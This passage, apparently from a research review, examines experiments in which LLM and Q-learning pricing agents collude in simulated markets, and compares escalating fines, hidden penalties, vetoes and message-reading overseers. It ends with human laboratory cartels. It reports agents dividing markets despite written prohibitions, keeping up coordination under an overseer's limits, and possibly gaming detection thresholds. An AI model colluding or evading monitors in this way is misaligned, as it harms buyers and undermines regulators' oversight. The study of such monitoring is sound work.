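| 1 | Mild | Above 0 | or above 0 | Anything less even than that |
| 2 | Moderate | Above 0.25 | or above 0.15 | 49.2 and 24.2 |
| 3 | Strong | Above 0.75 | or above 0.50 | 54.2 and 19.2 |
| 4 | Severe | Above 1.50 | or above 0.80 | 61.7 and 11.7 |

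A run also reaches tier 3 if the two measures exceed 0.50 and 0.30 together, and tier 4 if they exceed 1.0 and 0.50.

In every row of the last column, the firms together make 73.3 units of each product, so the price stays at 63.33. Two firms can therefore go from the competitive benchmark to "severe" collusion without buyers paying more. Each firm earns 150 more per round at the start of tier 4, but only because the firm that makes each product cheaply makes more of it.

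Tier 0 is hard to reach even for competing firms. If both firms' quantities varied a little around the benchmark, the more specialised of the two would usually be slightly above it, which is enough for tier 1. None of the 270 runs scored 0, so tier 1 is probably the best score a competitive market could realistically get.

### Results

The prohibition barely changed the scores, while the ladder moved most runs out of the top two tiers.

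| Regime | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Mean tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 10 runs | 16 | 19 | 45 (50%) | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 10 | 18 | 22 | 40 (44.4%) | 3.02 |
| Ladder | 43 | 25 | 17 | 5 (5.6%) | 1.82 |

Without rules, the average firm's CV was about 0.56, meaning it put 78 percent of its output into one product. The share was almost the same with the prohibition but fell to 65 percent with the ladder, close to the 64 percent expected under competition. The average excess in concentration also fell, from 0.49 to 0.18, but this was a smaller drop than that in the average CV excess, which fell from 1.07 to 0.12.

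The ladder produced the lowest mean tier in all six pairings.

| Pairing | No rules | Prohibition | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

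GPT-5 Mini specialised more with the prohibition than without it, by 0.67 tiers. Describing market division to an agent might give it the idea, but chance is at least as good an explanation. With 15 runs in each cell, and assuming the usual spread between runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 tiers. The same caution applies to Grok-4 Fast's improvement of 0.80.

Without rules, mixed pairs scored slightly higher than identical pairs (3.22 against 2.98 on average). Keppo and colleagues found that differences between agents weakened collusion, including differences in patience, data access and algorithm. The agents in a mixed pair here differed only in their language model, which may have been too small a difference to matter. Keppo and colleagues also cite earlier theory in which some differences make collusion easier by giving each firm an obvious role. The cost gap gives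 each firm such a role here, since each makes one product more cheaply than its rival does.

The Controller took some enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs, and in those runs the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. Across all 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, or roughly three warnings and five fines per run. It suspended firms 12 times and refused 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination hadn't lasted long enough. It also granted 30 compliance credits, of which firms used 24.

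The 180 firms received only 12 suspensions and 30 credits between them, so this was mostly a test of warnings and fines. Suspensions and credits can have had little direct effect, although every published notice mentions the possibility of suspension. The Controller issued more fines than warnings, so many firms must have carried on after a warning.

### Six pairings and a p-value of 0.031

The researchers got a p-value of $4.7 \times 10^{-15}$ for the difference in mean tier between the ladder and no rules when they treated the 90 runs per regime as independent. But runs of the same pairing share the same models and prompts, so they resemble each other more than independent runs would. The researchers therefore also ran a more cautious test that used one number for each pairing, the change in its mean tier.

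This is a sign-flip test. If the ladder made no difference, each pairing's score would be as likely to rise as to fall. Six pairings allow $2^6 = 64$ combinations of rises and falls, all equally likely. The average change is largest when all six scores fall, which is what happened, or when all six rise. The two-sided p-value is the share of combinations at least this extreme:

$$p = \frac{2}{64} = 0.031$$

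With six pairings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. Six falls of a tenth of a tier would have given the same value, so it is evidence about the direction of the effect, not its size. The researchers report the same p-value for concentration and specialisation, but these aren't separate confirmations, because all three outcomes come from the same quantities.

The pairings aren't fully independent either, since they combine only three models. A sign-flip test on three independent units can't give a p-value below 0.25.

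The falls themselves are more informative, ranging from 0.87 to 1.73 tiers and averaging 1.28. Treating the six pairings as a random sample gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.7 tiers, a large effect even at the lower end. For the prohibition, the sign-flip test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.59, so there is no sign that it worked. It seems safe to conclude that the ladder reduced specialisation in these models, but whether it reduced collusion is much less certain.

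### Did the ladder help buyers?

The Oracle's detection and the tiers are both based on specialisation and concentration. A firm that learns to stay below the Oracle's thresholds will get a better score whether or not it charges buyers less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report prices or buyers' surplus, which would show whether firms improved their scores without charging less.

If two firms each made 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, and the ladder led them to make 27.5 units of each instead, their score would fall from 4 to 0, but buyers' surplus would fall from 3,613 to 1,513 a round. This is an extreme case, but the published results don't rule out a milder one. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring buyers' surplus separately from concentration.

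Cost advantages can also push a competing firm into a high tier. The tiers allow for the specialisation expected at the competitive benchmark, but not for a firm's best response when its rival produces more than that. If firm 2 makes 80 units of B and 5 of A, the most profitable response for firm 1 in that round is 57.5 units of A and 10 of B. Its CV is then 0.70, which puts it in tier 4, even though it gives up no profit and would pass a regret audit.

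Total profit averaged 79,829 per run without rules, 76,711 with the prohibition and 66,815 with the ladder. The reported "profit excess" of 26.63 for the firms without rules mainly reflects the length of the run, not enormous cartel profits, because it compares profit from the whole run with the two firms' competitive profit in a single round, 2,889.

The number of rounds in a run is not reported, but one published notice is from round 25, so a run lasted at least 25 rounds. The table shows the two firms' joint profit per round for some possible lengths. Competing firms would earn 2,889 and a perfect cartel 3,600.

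| Length of each run | No rules | Prohibition | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 rounds | 3,193 | 3,068 | 2,673 |
| 30 rounds | 2,661 | 2,557 | 2,227 |
| 50 rounds (as in Lin and colleagues) | 1,597 | 1,534 | 1,336 |

If the runs lasted 25 rounds, the firms without rules earned about 11 percent more than they would have by competing. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, those firms earned less than they would have by competing, most likely because they specialised but produced too much, as in the 80 and 5 pattern. In that case, buyers would have paid low prices in many of the markets that the researchers classed as severe collusion.

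Profit fell by 13,014 a run under the ladder, which the researchers attribute to both fines and lost collusive profit without separating the two. Five fines a run would total about 2,400 if each were 35 percent of a competitive profit, and about 8,500 if each took a firm's whole profit under market division. The firms also specialised less, which raised costs because they made more of the expensive product. If total output stayed at the competitive level, this would cost the two firms about 190 a round, or 4,750 over 25 rounds. Fines and higher production costs could therefore explain most of the fall in profit, and at the upper end all of it, without any reduction in prices.

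One firm's record suggests that the Controller sometimes fined firms that had no cartel profit to lose. The GPT-5 Mini firm notified of a 100 percent penalty rate had paid $3,028.20 in total, including a final $1,442 in round 11. Fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent on a profit of $1,442 add up to exactly $3,028.20, so the firm almost certainly earned $1,442 in each of three fined rounds. A competing firm would have earned $1,444, so even if the firm was still specialising, it gained no extra profit from doing so.

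The experiment can't show how often this happened because it had no group of firms known to be competing. The Controller took no action in only nine runs, so it must have acted in at least 34 of the 43 runs that ended in tier 1. The sanctions may have corrected those firms early, or the firms may have been competing from the start. Running the Oracle on scripted firms that play the competitive benchmark would measure its false positive rate, and it would cost almost nothing because scripted firms need no language model.

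Tran and Yu show why such a control is worth having. They measure agents that can't collude, such as a trader with no rivals, the same way as the others. In their simulated asset market, one small trained model scored 1.18 on a scale where 1 is a full cartel, and earned as much as a cartel member would. It traded the same way when alone, so its high score came from a fixed habit rather than collusion.

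### Fines, notices or both

The ladder differs from the prohibition in more than its fines. Its notices also reminded firms every round of their standing and the possible penalties, and advised them to diversify. Any of these could have changed the firms' behaviour. The main experiment compares only complete regimes, and the researchers haven't published the results of their earlier tests with different fines and credits.

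Evidence from other settings suggests that wording can matter a great deal. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, had three agents contribute to a common fund under a rule that eliminated one of them if the fund fell short. In some games, the rule's text included a sentence saying that the poorest agent would be eliminated. In others, Chen deleted that sentence but left the rule itself unchanged. With GPT-5.1 in single-round games, a poorest agent was eliminated 81 percent of the time with the sentence and 22 percent without it. Over three rounds, the rate without the sentence rose to 65 percent, as agents worked out the rule from what happened.

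The ladder's notices may have had a similar effect, at least for a while. If the runs lasted 25 rounds or more, the Controller fined a firm in fewer than 10 percent of rounds on average. That would be too seldom to make constant market division unprofitable, even if every fine took the whole round's profit. Firms didn't divide the market constantly, so the rate in the rounds when they did may have been much higher. But the researchers report neither that rate nor the total amount of the fines, so readers can't check whether the fines alone were large enough to deter collusion. If they weren't, a notice that exaggerated the penalties could have helped deter it.

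The prohibition was as clear as the notices that firms should not specialise, but they specialised anyway. This is the best argument that the notices' advice was not enough on its own. The ladder must have added something that mattered, whether that was the fines, the threat of them or the constant reminders. Testing a ladder that sent the same notices but never collected a fine would help to separate these.

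Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude more broadly that written prohibitions don't reliably constrain agents that are trying to maximise something. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* supports this for markets, reporting collusion even when prompts included an explicit intent not to collude. Garra found that a written warning lowered prices in a different market but left them above the competitive level.

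Outside markets, though, a prohibition can work very well. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave agents a confidential file that they weren't allowed to pass to another organisation without approval. With no rule in the prompt, agents broke the restriction in 46 of 384 runs. A brief rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed rule reduced it to zero. The detailed rule explained, for example, that relabelling the file didn't lift the restriction.

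Obeying was easier in that experiment. The agent only had to avoid one clearly defined act, and it earned 9 points for asking for approval, compared with 10 for breaking the rule. A firm in the two-product market has to judge for itself how much specialisation is too much. The prohibition also included an instruction to maximise profit, which may have seemed to conflict with limiting specialisation. A prohibition that gave a number for the acceptable degree of specialisation might have worked better. In a separate test on shared resources, Abdullah X found that agents changed their requests when told the size of a cap, even though the cap stayed the same.

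### Replications and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication by early December 2026, and the work that cites the experiment has not examined its measures closely. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), for example, describes it as proof that strict enforcement is required to curb collusion, while noting that the set-up had only two agents and a fixed protocol. The experiment can't support a claim that strong because it compared only one ladder with one short prohibition. A better prohibition, a different penalty or a change in what the agents can see might have worked as well.

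Newer models have also replaced the three in the ladder experiment, and such results don't carry over reliably from one model to another. In Chen's games, the safest rule for one model was among the most dangerous for others. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three forms of oversight on pricing agents and found that the best one depended on the model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive benchmark, but GPT-5.4 mini, a later release than the ladder experiment's GPT-5 Mini, stayed above that benchmark under all three forms.

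## Other simulated markets with penalties or oversight

In the ladder experiments, penalties were both announced and collected, so the results can't show which of the two changed the agents' behaviour. Garra tested a warning and a financial penalty separately. Other researchers have tried a veto over prices, an overseer that reads sellers' messages, and penalties that apply only while an algorithm is learning.

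### A penalty the sellers didn't know about

Garra ran pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents for 300 rounds in the Bertrand market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Some agents got the high-price prompt, which warns against undermining profitability, and others got the low-price prompt, which mentions that lower prices sell more. Garra ran each intervention seven times with each prompt.

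The financial penalty follows Harrington's 2005 model, in which damages grow with the overcharge. In round $t$, seller $i$ sees its profit $\pi_{i,t}$ reduced to

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,t} = \pi_{i,t} - \phi_t X_{i,t}$$

where $\phi_t$ is the chance of detection and $X_{i,t}$ is the seller's accumulated overcharge. Garra subtracts this expected penalty every round instead of drawing fines at random. A seller's overcharge in a round is the amount by which its price exceeds 1.473, times the units it sells. The accumulated figure is 90 percent of the previous round's figure plus 15 percent of the new overcharge, so an old overcharge loses half its weight in under seven rounds.

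The chance of detection is zero for the first 24 rounds. After that it is at least 2 percent, and it rises once the collusion index, averaged over 25 rounds, exceeds 0.2. At a steady monopoly price it reaches 66 percent. A jump in price from the previous round increases it slightly.

The table shows what each seller earns per round if both hold the same price long enough for the penalty to settle.

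| Common price | Collusion index | Profit before penalty | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0 | 22.29 | 0 | 22.29 |
| 1.56 | 0.19 | 25.78 | 0.12 | 25.66 |
| 1.65 | 0.39 | 28.93 | 2.05 | 26.88 |
| 1.73 | 0.57 | 31.20 | 5.19 | 26.01 |
| 1.925 | 1 | 33.75 | 16.33 | 17.42 |

The penalty takes almost half of the monopoly profit, but it doesn't make all collusion unprofitable. Two sellers who knew the formula could settle on a price of about 1.65 and still earn 21 percent more than they would by competing.

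The formula tolerates small mistakes about costs. Suppose the monitor believes a unit costs the sellers 1 when it really costs 1.10. Competing sellers would then charge about 1.56, and the penalty would take less than 1 percent of their profit. If the real cost were 1.20, they would charge about 1.65 and the penalty would take about 10 percent of their profit, though they had done nothing wrong.

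Sellers also don't need compliance credits, because a seller that returns to the competitive price adds no new overcharge, and its old overcharge shrinks by 10 percent a round.

### What the warning and the penalty achieved

The warning was two sentences in the prompt telling the agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties, but no penalty followed. Garra's remaining intervention added a third seller that set its prices at random. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds.

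| Intervention | Price, high-price prompt | Index, high-price prompt | Runs above the competitive price, high-price prompt | Index, low-price prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | −0.571 |

With the low-price prompt, the average price was below the competitive benchmark even without a regulator, so there was little collusion to remove. The high-price prompt is a better test of the sanctions, and with it the penalty seems to reduce collusion more than the warning does.

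Seven runs are too few to be sure of that. Garra's statistical tests compare the two prompts within each intervention, not the interventions with each other. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.23 on the index for the difference between two seven-run averages. The penalty improved on no regulator by 0.49, or about two standard errors, which is borderline. The warning improved on it by 0.33, or about 1.4 standard errors. The penalty and the warning differ by only 0.16, which could easily be chance.

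The average price under the penalty, 1.508, probably also combines two different outcomes. In the last 50 rounds, sellers with the high-price prompt lost an average of 4.7 percent of their profit to penalties, but they would have lost only about 0.2 percent if every run had settled near the average price. Most likely, a few runs stayed at around 1.70 while the others fell below the competitive price. Seven runs are too few to show why the same penalty worked in some markets and not in others, which a monitor would want to know.

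The size of the penalty may matter too. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also reports an experiment in which fines were actually deducted from profit. The LLM Warden's fines of a few percent had little effect on DeepSeek-R1 sellers. Garra's formula would take about 17 percent of profit at the price the unregulated sellers reached.

### A third seller that doesn't cooperate

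The random seller picks a price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round, regardless of what the others do. Because buyers have another option, the competitive price for the two LLM agents falls to 1.389 and their best joint price to 1.563. The index of −0.367 uses these new benchmarks, so it isn't on the same scale as the other figures in the table.

Prices are easier to compare. Under the high-price prompt they fell by 0.405, while the competitive benchmark fell by 0.084, so ordinary competition from an extra seller explains only about a fifth of the drop. The agents also stopped following each other's prices. Without a regulator, an agent's price in the later rounds tended to move with its rival's previous price (coefficient 0.17). With the random seller present, the coefficient was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

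Adding sellers doesn't always lower markups. Keppo and colleagues found higher markups with three patient LLM agents than with two. They also found that prices stayed near the competitive level when LLM agents faced Q-learning sellers, which they attribute to the two kinds of algorithm being unable to interpret each other's signals. The effect of an extra seller probably depends on whether it joins the collusion.

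A monitor could in principle run such a seller itself. At the prices in Garra's experiment, the seller would sell about 21 units a round and earn about 10, assuming the same unit cost as the others, so it could pay for itself if its fixed costs were low. Garra is wary of the idea because it adds a participant to the market and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark, which isn't obviously good. One advantage over every sanction on the ladder is that nobody has to decide who is guilty.

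### Announced and hidden penalties

Garra's financial penalty changed the agents' feedback without threatening them, because Garra never told them about it and showed them only the reduced profit figures. A keyword search of their notes found no clear sign that any of them suspected a regulator. In contrast, agents under the ladder received notices every round of their standing and the possible penalties, so they could change course before losing any money.

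Hiding the penalty helps researchers, because any effect must come from the money and not from the wording of a notice. It also makes thresholds harder to exploit, since an agent that doesn't know about the 0.2 threshold can't deliberately price just below it, although it might drift there by trial and error.

The drawback is that an agent can misunderstand why its profit fell. In round 168 of one run, an agent charged 1.70 while its rival charged 1.69. It recorded a profit of 26.16 and blamed its rival's lower price, describing the result as "indicating severe penalty for being undercut". But charging one cent more than a rival reduces a seller's profit by only about 0.53 in this market. The regulator's hidden penalty, about 3.7 at those prices, accounts for nearly all of the remaining shortfall.

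That mistake may have helped, since an agent that fears being undercut has a reason to lower its price. Another agent could just as well decide that demand had weakened, or raise its price to recover the lost profit. A hidden penalty relies on agents drawing a useful lesson from a wrong explanation, a problem that can be avoided by giving the reason in a notice.

The agents' notes provide some evidence on how each intervention worked. Garra reports 1,610 sentences about price wars without a regulator, 503 with the warning, 670 with the penalty and 160 with the random seller. These raw counts are misleading because the first appears to come from all 42 runs of the original replication, and the others from 14 runs each. The averages are about 38, 36, 48 and 11 sentences per run. By this measure, the warning barely changed how often agents wrote about price wars, the penalty may have increased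 it, and only the random seller clearly reduced it.

Outside a simulation, a penalty is unlikely to stay hidden for long. The monitor would send the fine to the seller's owner, who would want to know the reason. The agent would see the fine only if the owner entered it in the profit data, perhaps months after the rounds that caused it. LLM agents might also learn the formula elsewhere. Fish and colleagues point out that published antitrust research and case documents may influence how future models set prices.

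Garra's experiment tested announcing a penalty and collecting it, each without the other. Nobody has yet tested all four combinations of the two in the same market, so it is unclear whether a warning makes a collected penalty more effective.

### Logging, revision and veto

A regulator can also intervene before a price reaches buyers. Anto and Vazquez compared three forms of oversight in a repeated pricing market with two sellers. Under passive logging, the regulator only recorded what the agents did. Under revision, an agent had one chance to reconsider its price. Under a veto, the regulator could block the price.

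The veto appears about twice as effective as revision overall, with reported coefficients of −0.89 and −0.46 on an index of high pricing, but the order wasn't the same for every model. The veto worked best on Claude Sonnet 4, while revision took DeepSeek-Chat V3 past the competitive benchmark. A monitor that used one method for the whole market would therefore be too lenient with some sellers and possibly too strict with others.

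The models also seem to have understood the rule differently. Depending on the model, an agent's notes treated the limit as a target, a boundary, or a price the agent had found itself. This could explain why the same limit led to different prices.

Anto and Vazquez compared three places where an agent's strategy might appear: its private notes, its public justification, and a structured form in which it disclosed its conduct. The form was the most informative, but none reliably showed how the agent understood the rule. This is one more reason for a monitor to rely mainly on prices.

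A veto works much like the milder form of suspension, so it also needs a good estimate of the competitive price. A seller can collude just below the price limit if it is too high, while a limit that is too low forces an efficient seller to sell at a loss or leave the market.

Logging doesn't penalise the seller and probably does little by itself, but later steps may depend on it. Bichler and colleagues recommend recording the model version, the prompt, the market data the agent saw, its memory, the recommended price and any human override. A monitor could then use the log to rerun a seller's decisions before fining it. They also suggest that platforms could give agents delayed or summarised data instead of rivals' full price histories, though they warn that this doesn't guarantee competitive prices.

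### An overseer in an auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied explicit collusion, where sellers can talk to each other. Five LLM sellers and five LLM buyers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 dollars to a buyer. In the main setting, GPT-4.1 sellers could send one another a message each round.

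In the oversight condition, the prompt warned that sellers caught colluding would lose their trading licence. Another LLM read the messages and scored them for collusion. If it gave the top score, all the sellers were limited to five-character messages for the rest of the session and again threatened with losing their licences. In another condition, the seller's chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission any agent that didn't maintain healthy profit margins.

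| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

Oversight lowered the average price by 4.28 dollars, but it isn't clear that the threat of losing a licence was responsible. The overseer's punishment limited messages, which took away most of the sellers' ability to communicate, and the price under oversight was close to the price in sessions without any messages. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate within the limit, which suggests that the threat didn't stop them. Testing the same threat without a limit on messages would separate the two explanations.

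The study treats 90 dollars as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value, but with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from 80 to 100 would let everybody trade. Price alone is therefore a weak measure of collusion here, and trade volume is more informative. If most trades took place near the average price, sellers made about 43 of a possible 150 sales in a session with messages and 58 in one with oversight. Buyers' combined gain would have roughly doubled, from about 400 dollars to 800.

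Pressure from the chief executive completely cancelled the effect of oversight. The agents faced announced threats from both the regulator and their owner, and they responded to the owner's. This supports fining the owner, who writes the prompt and can remove the threat from it. The pressure's effect on profit is less clear. Without oversight, it lowered the sellers' total profit from 451 to 378 dollars, because sellers who held out for 96 dollars made few sales, but with oversight it raised total profit from 365 to 450 dollars. Profits varied so much between sessions that either change could be due to chance.

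### Penalties during training

Some researchers build the penalty into the learning algorithm. An early example is *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024). It simulates two platforms that use Q-learning algorithms to set the prices they charge buyers and sellers for access, much as a game console charges players and developers. When users strongly valued having other users on the same platform, the profit version of the collusion index exceeded 0.7.

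The researchers then subtracted a penalty from what the algorithm learned after each round. For each side of the market, the penalty was a coefficient $\rho$ times the amount by which the platform's price exceeded the average of the two platforms' prices. Collusion fell sharply as $\rho$ rose, and at a $\rho$ of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the market, the index fell to about 0.3, the level without any such network effects. Much larger penalties sometimes pushed it below zero.

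Neither platform pays this penalty if both charge the monopoly price, because neither is above the average. The penalty must work by discouraging a platform from charging more than the other while it is still experimenting, which makes it costly to lead a price rise. In a real market, it would also penalize a competing seller that charges more because its product is better or costs more to make.

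The platforms in this simulation had a discount factor of 0.05, so they gave the next round only a twentieth of the weight of the current one and had little reason to fear a price war. Chica and colleagues argue from further tests that the platforms were nevertheless colluding tacitly, but some of the high prices may have come from poor learning. In that case, the penalty corrected the learning rather than breaking up a cartel.

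*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents CURB, a method that targets retaliation directly, based on the theory that collusion lasts because sellers punish price cuts. Over the last 500 rounds, CURB compares the prices a seller charged after its rival priced low with those it charged after the rival priced high. It measures the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of price probabilities.

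Suppose a seller charges 1.50 with 70 percent probability after its rival sets a low price and 10 percent probability after a high one, and otherwise charges 1.80. The distance between these two pricing patterns is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. CURB multiplies this distance by a penalty strength $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the seller's reward. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the seller loses 0.12 per round, in units where each seller's monopoly profit is 1.

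Such a penalty is smaller than the gain from collusion, which is about 0.34 in the same units. It works by making retaliation, rather than high prices, costly. If retaliation stops, a seller can undercut its rival without starting a price war, and the high price becomes hard to sustain.

Two sellers that always charge the monopoly price, whatever the other does, avoid the penalty because they never retaliate. To close this loophole, CURB also gives each algorithm five invented examples every 100 rounds. In these examples, the seller undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't respond, which teaches the algorithm that undercutting is profitable.

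In the Calvano market, with 20 runs for each condition, the profit index fell from 0.88 without CURB to about 0.003 with $\lambda$ at 0.2. A $\lambda$ of 0.05 had almost no effect. The retaliation penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone did almost nothing. With three sellers, CURB needed a $\lambda$ of 0.5 to bring the index near zero. It also worked in a Cournot market, and it substantially reduced collusion among sellers that used neural networks instead of a table.

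The researchers also prove that a strong enough penalty rules out collusion that depends on retaliation between two sellers. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be at least the gap between the best and worst profit a seller can make in a round. That gap is about 1 in the Calvano market, but the largest $\lambda$ in the experiments was 0.5, so the proof doesn't explain why the experiments worked.

CURB may be less suitable for real markets, where competing sellers also respond to each other. Tran and Yu calculated that a seller maximising only its current profit matches part of a rival's price cut. CURB would also penalise this response. If fuel costs rise and fall for all sellers, their prices will move together, and the algorithm may treat that as retaliation too. The simulated market had fixed costs and demand, so the best competitive response was to keep the same price.

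### Why a training penalty isn't a fine

A fine takes money from a firm, whereas a training penalty only changes a number inside the learning algorithm and lets the owner keep all of the actual profit. A mistaken penalty therefore does little harm, since no innocent firm loses money and the developer can run the training again. But owners also have no reason to adopt such a penalty. CURB would cost a pair of successful colluders nearly a third of their profit, so a regulator would have to require it and then check that the firm had used it. Chica and colleagues likewise expect their own penalty to work only if regulators enforce it.

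Another difference is that an algorithm in training can adjust gradually to a penalty over millions of rounds, whereas a deployed seller might be fined only a handful of times. If the owner has switched learning off, as is likely for an algorithm that experiments with prices, a fine does not change the algorithm's behaviour. If learning is on, the effect of one fine fades. With the learning rate of 0.15 that both Q-learning studies used, only 20 percent of a fine's effect on an estimate remains after ten more updates to that estimate.

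LLM agents fall in between. A fine doesn't change the model's weights, but the agent can read about it in its market history and respond in the next round. Garra's hidden penalty worked this way, so it was much closer to a real fine than CURB is.

Connecting a penalty with the conduct that caused it can also be hard. When a Q-learning seller is fined, the algorithm lowers its estimate of the value of the price it charged just before, even if the monitor was responding to the last 25 rounds. Idowu and colleagues suggest spreading the penalty over the recent rounds that contributed to the outcome, which a developer can do in training but a monitor can't easily do from outside. They also warn that an owner could make a small change to a sanctioned model and present it as a new one with a clean record. A ladder of sanctions can prevent this by attaching the record to the firm, but a training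 requirement can't, because every new version needs to go through the training again.

### Which comparisons the designs allow

The table sets these experiments beside the ladder. Garra's results are for the high-price prompt.

| Study | Agents | Penalty or oversight | Announced to the agent? | Runs per condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Pairs of three LLMs | Notices, fines and suspension | Yes | 90 | Mean tier from 3.10 to 1.82 |
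| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Warning, never carried out | Yes | 7 | Price index from 0.57 to 0.24 |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Deduction that grows with the overcharge | No | 7 | Price index from 0.57 to 0.08 |
| Anto and Vazquez | Three LLMs | Logging, revision or veto | Visible when applied | – | Best method differs by model |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Five GPT-4.1 sellers | Licence threat and limit on messages | Yes | 10 in the baseline | Trade price from 90.52 to 86.24 |
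| Chica and colleagues | Q-learning platforms | Charge on above-average prices | Part of the learning rule | 100 in the main tests | Profit index from above 0.7 to about 0.3 |
| Sivachandran and Paleja | Q-learning sellers | Charge on retaliation, plus invented experiences | Part of the learning rule | 20 | Profit index from 0.88 to about 0 |

Comparisons within a single study are the safest. Garra can compare each intervention with a market that has no regulator, and Anto and Vazquez can compare forms of oversight on the same model. Sivachandran and Paleja's design best separates the effects of each part of their method, since they tested each part separately and at several strengths. Agrawal and colleagues can show that their oversight package lowered prices, but not which part of it did.

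The results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods. CURB and Garra's penalty both used the Calvano market, but one retrained simple algorithms over three million rounds, while the other changed the information given to an already trained language model over 300 rounds. The ladder's score measures specialisation and concentration, so it can't be converted into a price index. The table doesn't show whether the ladder would have done better or worse than a simple deduction that grows with the overcharge.

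Answering that would take an experiment with the same agents and market under four conditions, with the penalty either announced or not and either collected or not. Judging by the variation between Garra's runs, reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between the warning and the hidden penalty would take more than 100 runs per condition. Garra's experiments cost about 100 dollars in total, so this one would be affordable even at five or ten times that price.

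## Evidence from people and firms under escalating penalties

The record of penalties is much longer for people than for software. Economists have fined paid participants for fixing prices in laboratory experiments, and environmental agencies have warned, inspected and fined real firms for decades.

### Laboratory cartels

In a laboratory cartel, participants act as sellers and can discuss prices before setting them, but their agreements are not binding. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, divided 156 students in Amsterdam into groups of three. Each seller picked a price from 101 to 110 for an identical product that cost 100, and the lowest price won all the sales, so the competitive price was 101. Groups stayed together for at least 20 rounds.

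Some groups couldn't talk, while others could discuss prices for up to a minute if all three members agreed. In a third set, groups that talked had a 15 percent chance each round of being fined 10 percent of revenue. The remaining groups faced the same fine but could also use a leniency programme, which waived the fine for the first member to report the cartel and halved it for the second.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger experiment with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Pairs of sellers with similar products chose prices from 0 to 12. Each seller earned 100 points a round when both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 when both charged the monopoly price of 9. If one charged 7 while the other charged 9, the first earned 296 and the second earned 20. Once two sellers had discussed prices, an authority had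 a 10 percent chance per round of catching them and fining each one 200 points. Some pairs were also offered leniency for reporting the cartel, and others could earn a reward for reporting it, paid out of the partner's fine.

| | No fines | Fines | Fines and leniency | Fines and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinloopen and Soetevent: rounds with price talks | 47% | 27% | 13% | – |
| Hinloopen and Soetevent: rounds priced above the competitive level | 60% | 50% | 16% | – |
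| Bigoni and colleagues: rounds with a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Bigoni and colleagues: average price | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |
| Bigoni and colleagues: average price within cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels by about 40 percent in both experiments, but they didn't lower prices in either. In Amsterdam, the share of rounds with high prices fell from 60 to 50 percent, a drop that could easily be chance. In the larger experiment, the average price rose, but the increase is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is safer to conclude that the fines failed to lower prices than that they raised them.

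The higher price within cartels is better established. Bigoni and colleagues counted a cartel as existing until the authority caught it, even if the agreement had long since broken down, which lowers the average cartel price in sessions without fines. But the difference remains in the round when two sellers first talked, where the average price was 5.93 without fines and 6.99 with them.

One cause was that sellers used the fine to punish partners who cheated. Without leniency, reporting a cartel cost both members 200 points, yet 29 percent of sellers whose partner had cheated still reported. When the researchers removed the option to report, the average cartel price in the Rome sessions fell from 5.03 to 3.55. They also ran sessions in which no two sellers met twice, so punishing a cheat could bring no later benefit. Cheated sellers still reported 32 percent of the time, compared with 20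 percent in the ordinary Rome sessions, so people will apparently accept a fine to punish a cheat even when they have nothing to gain.

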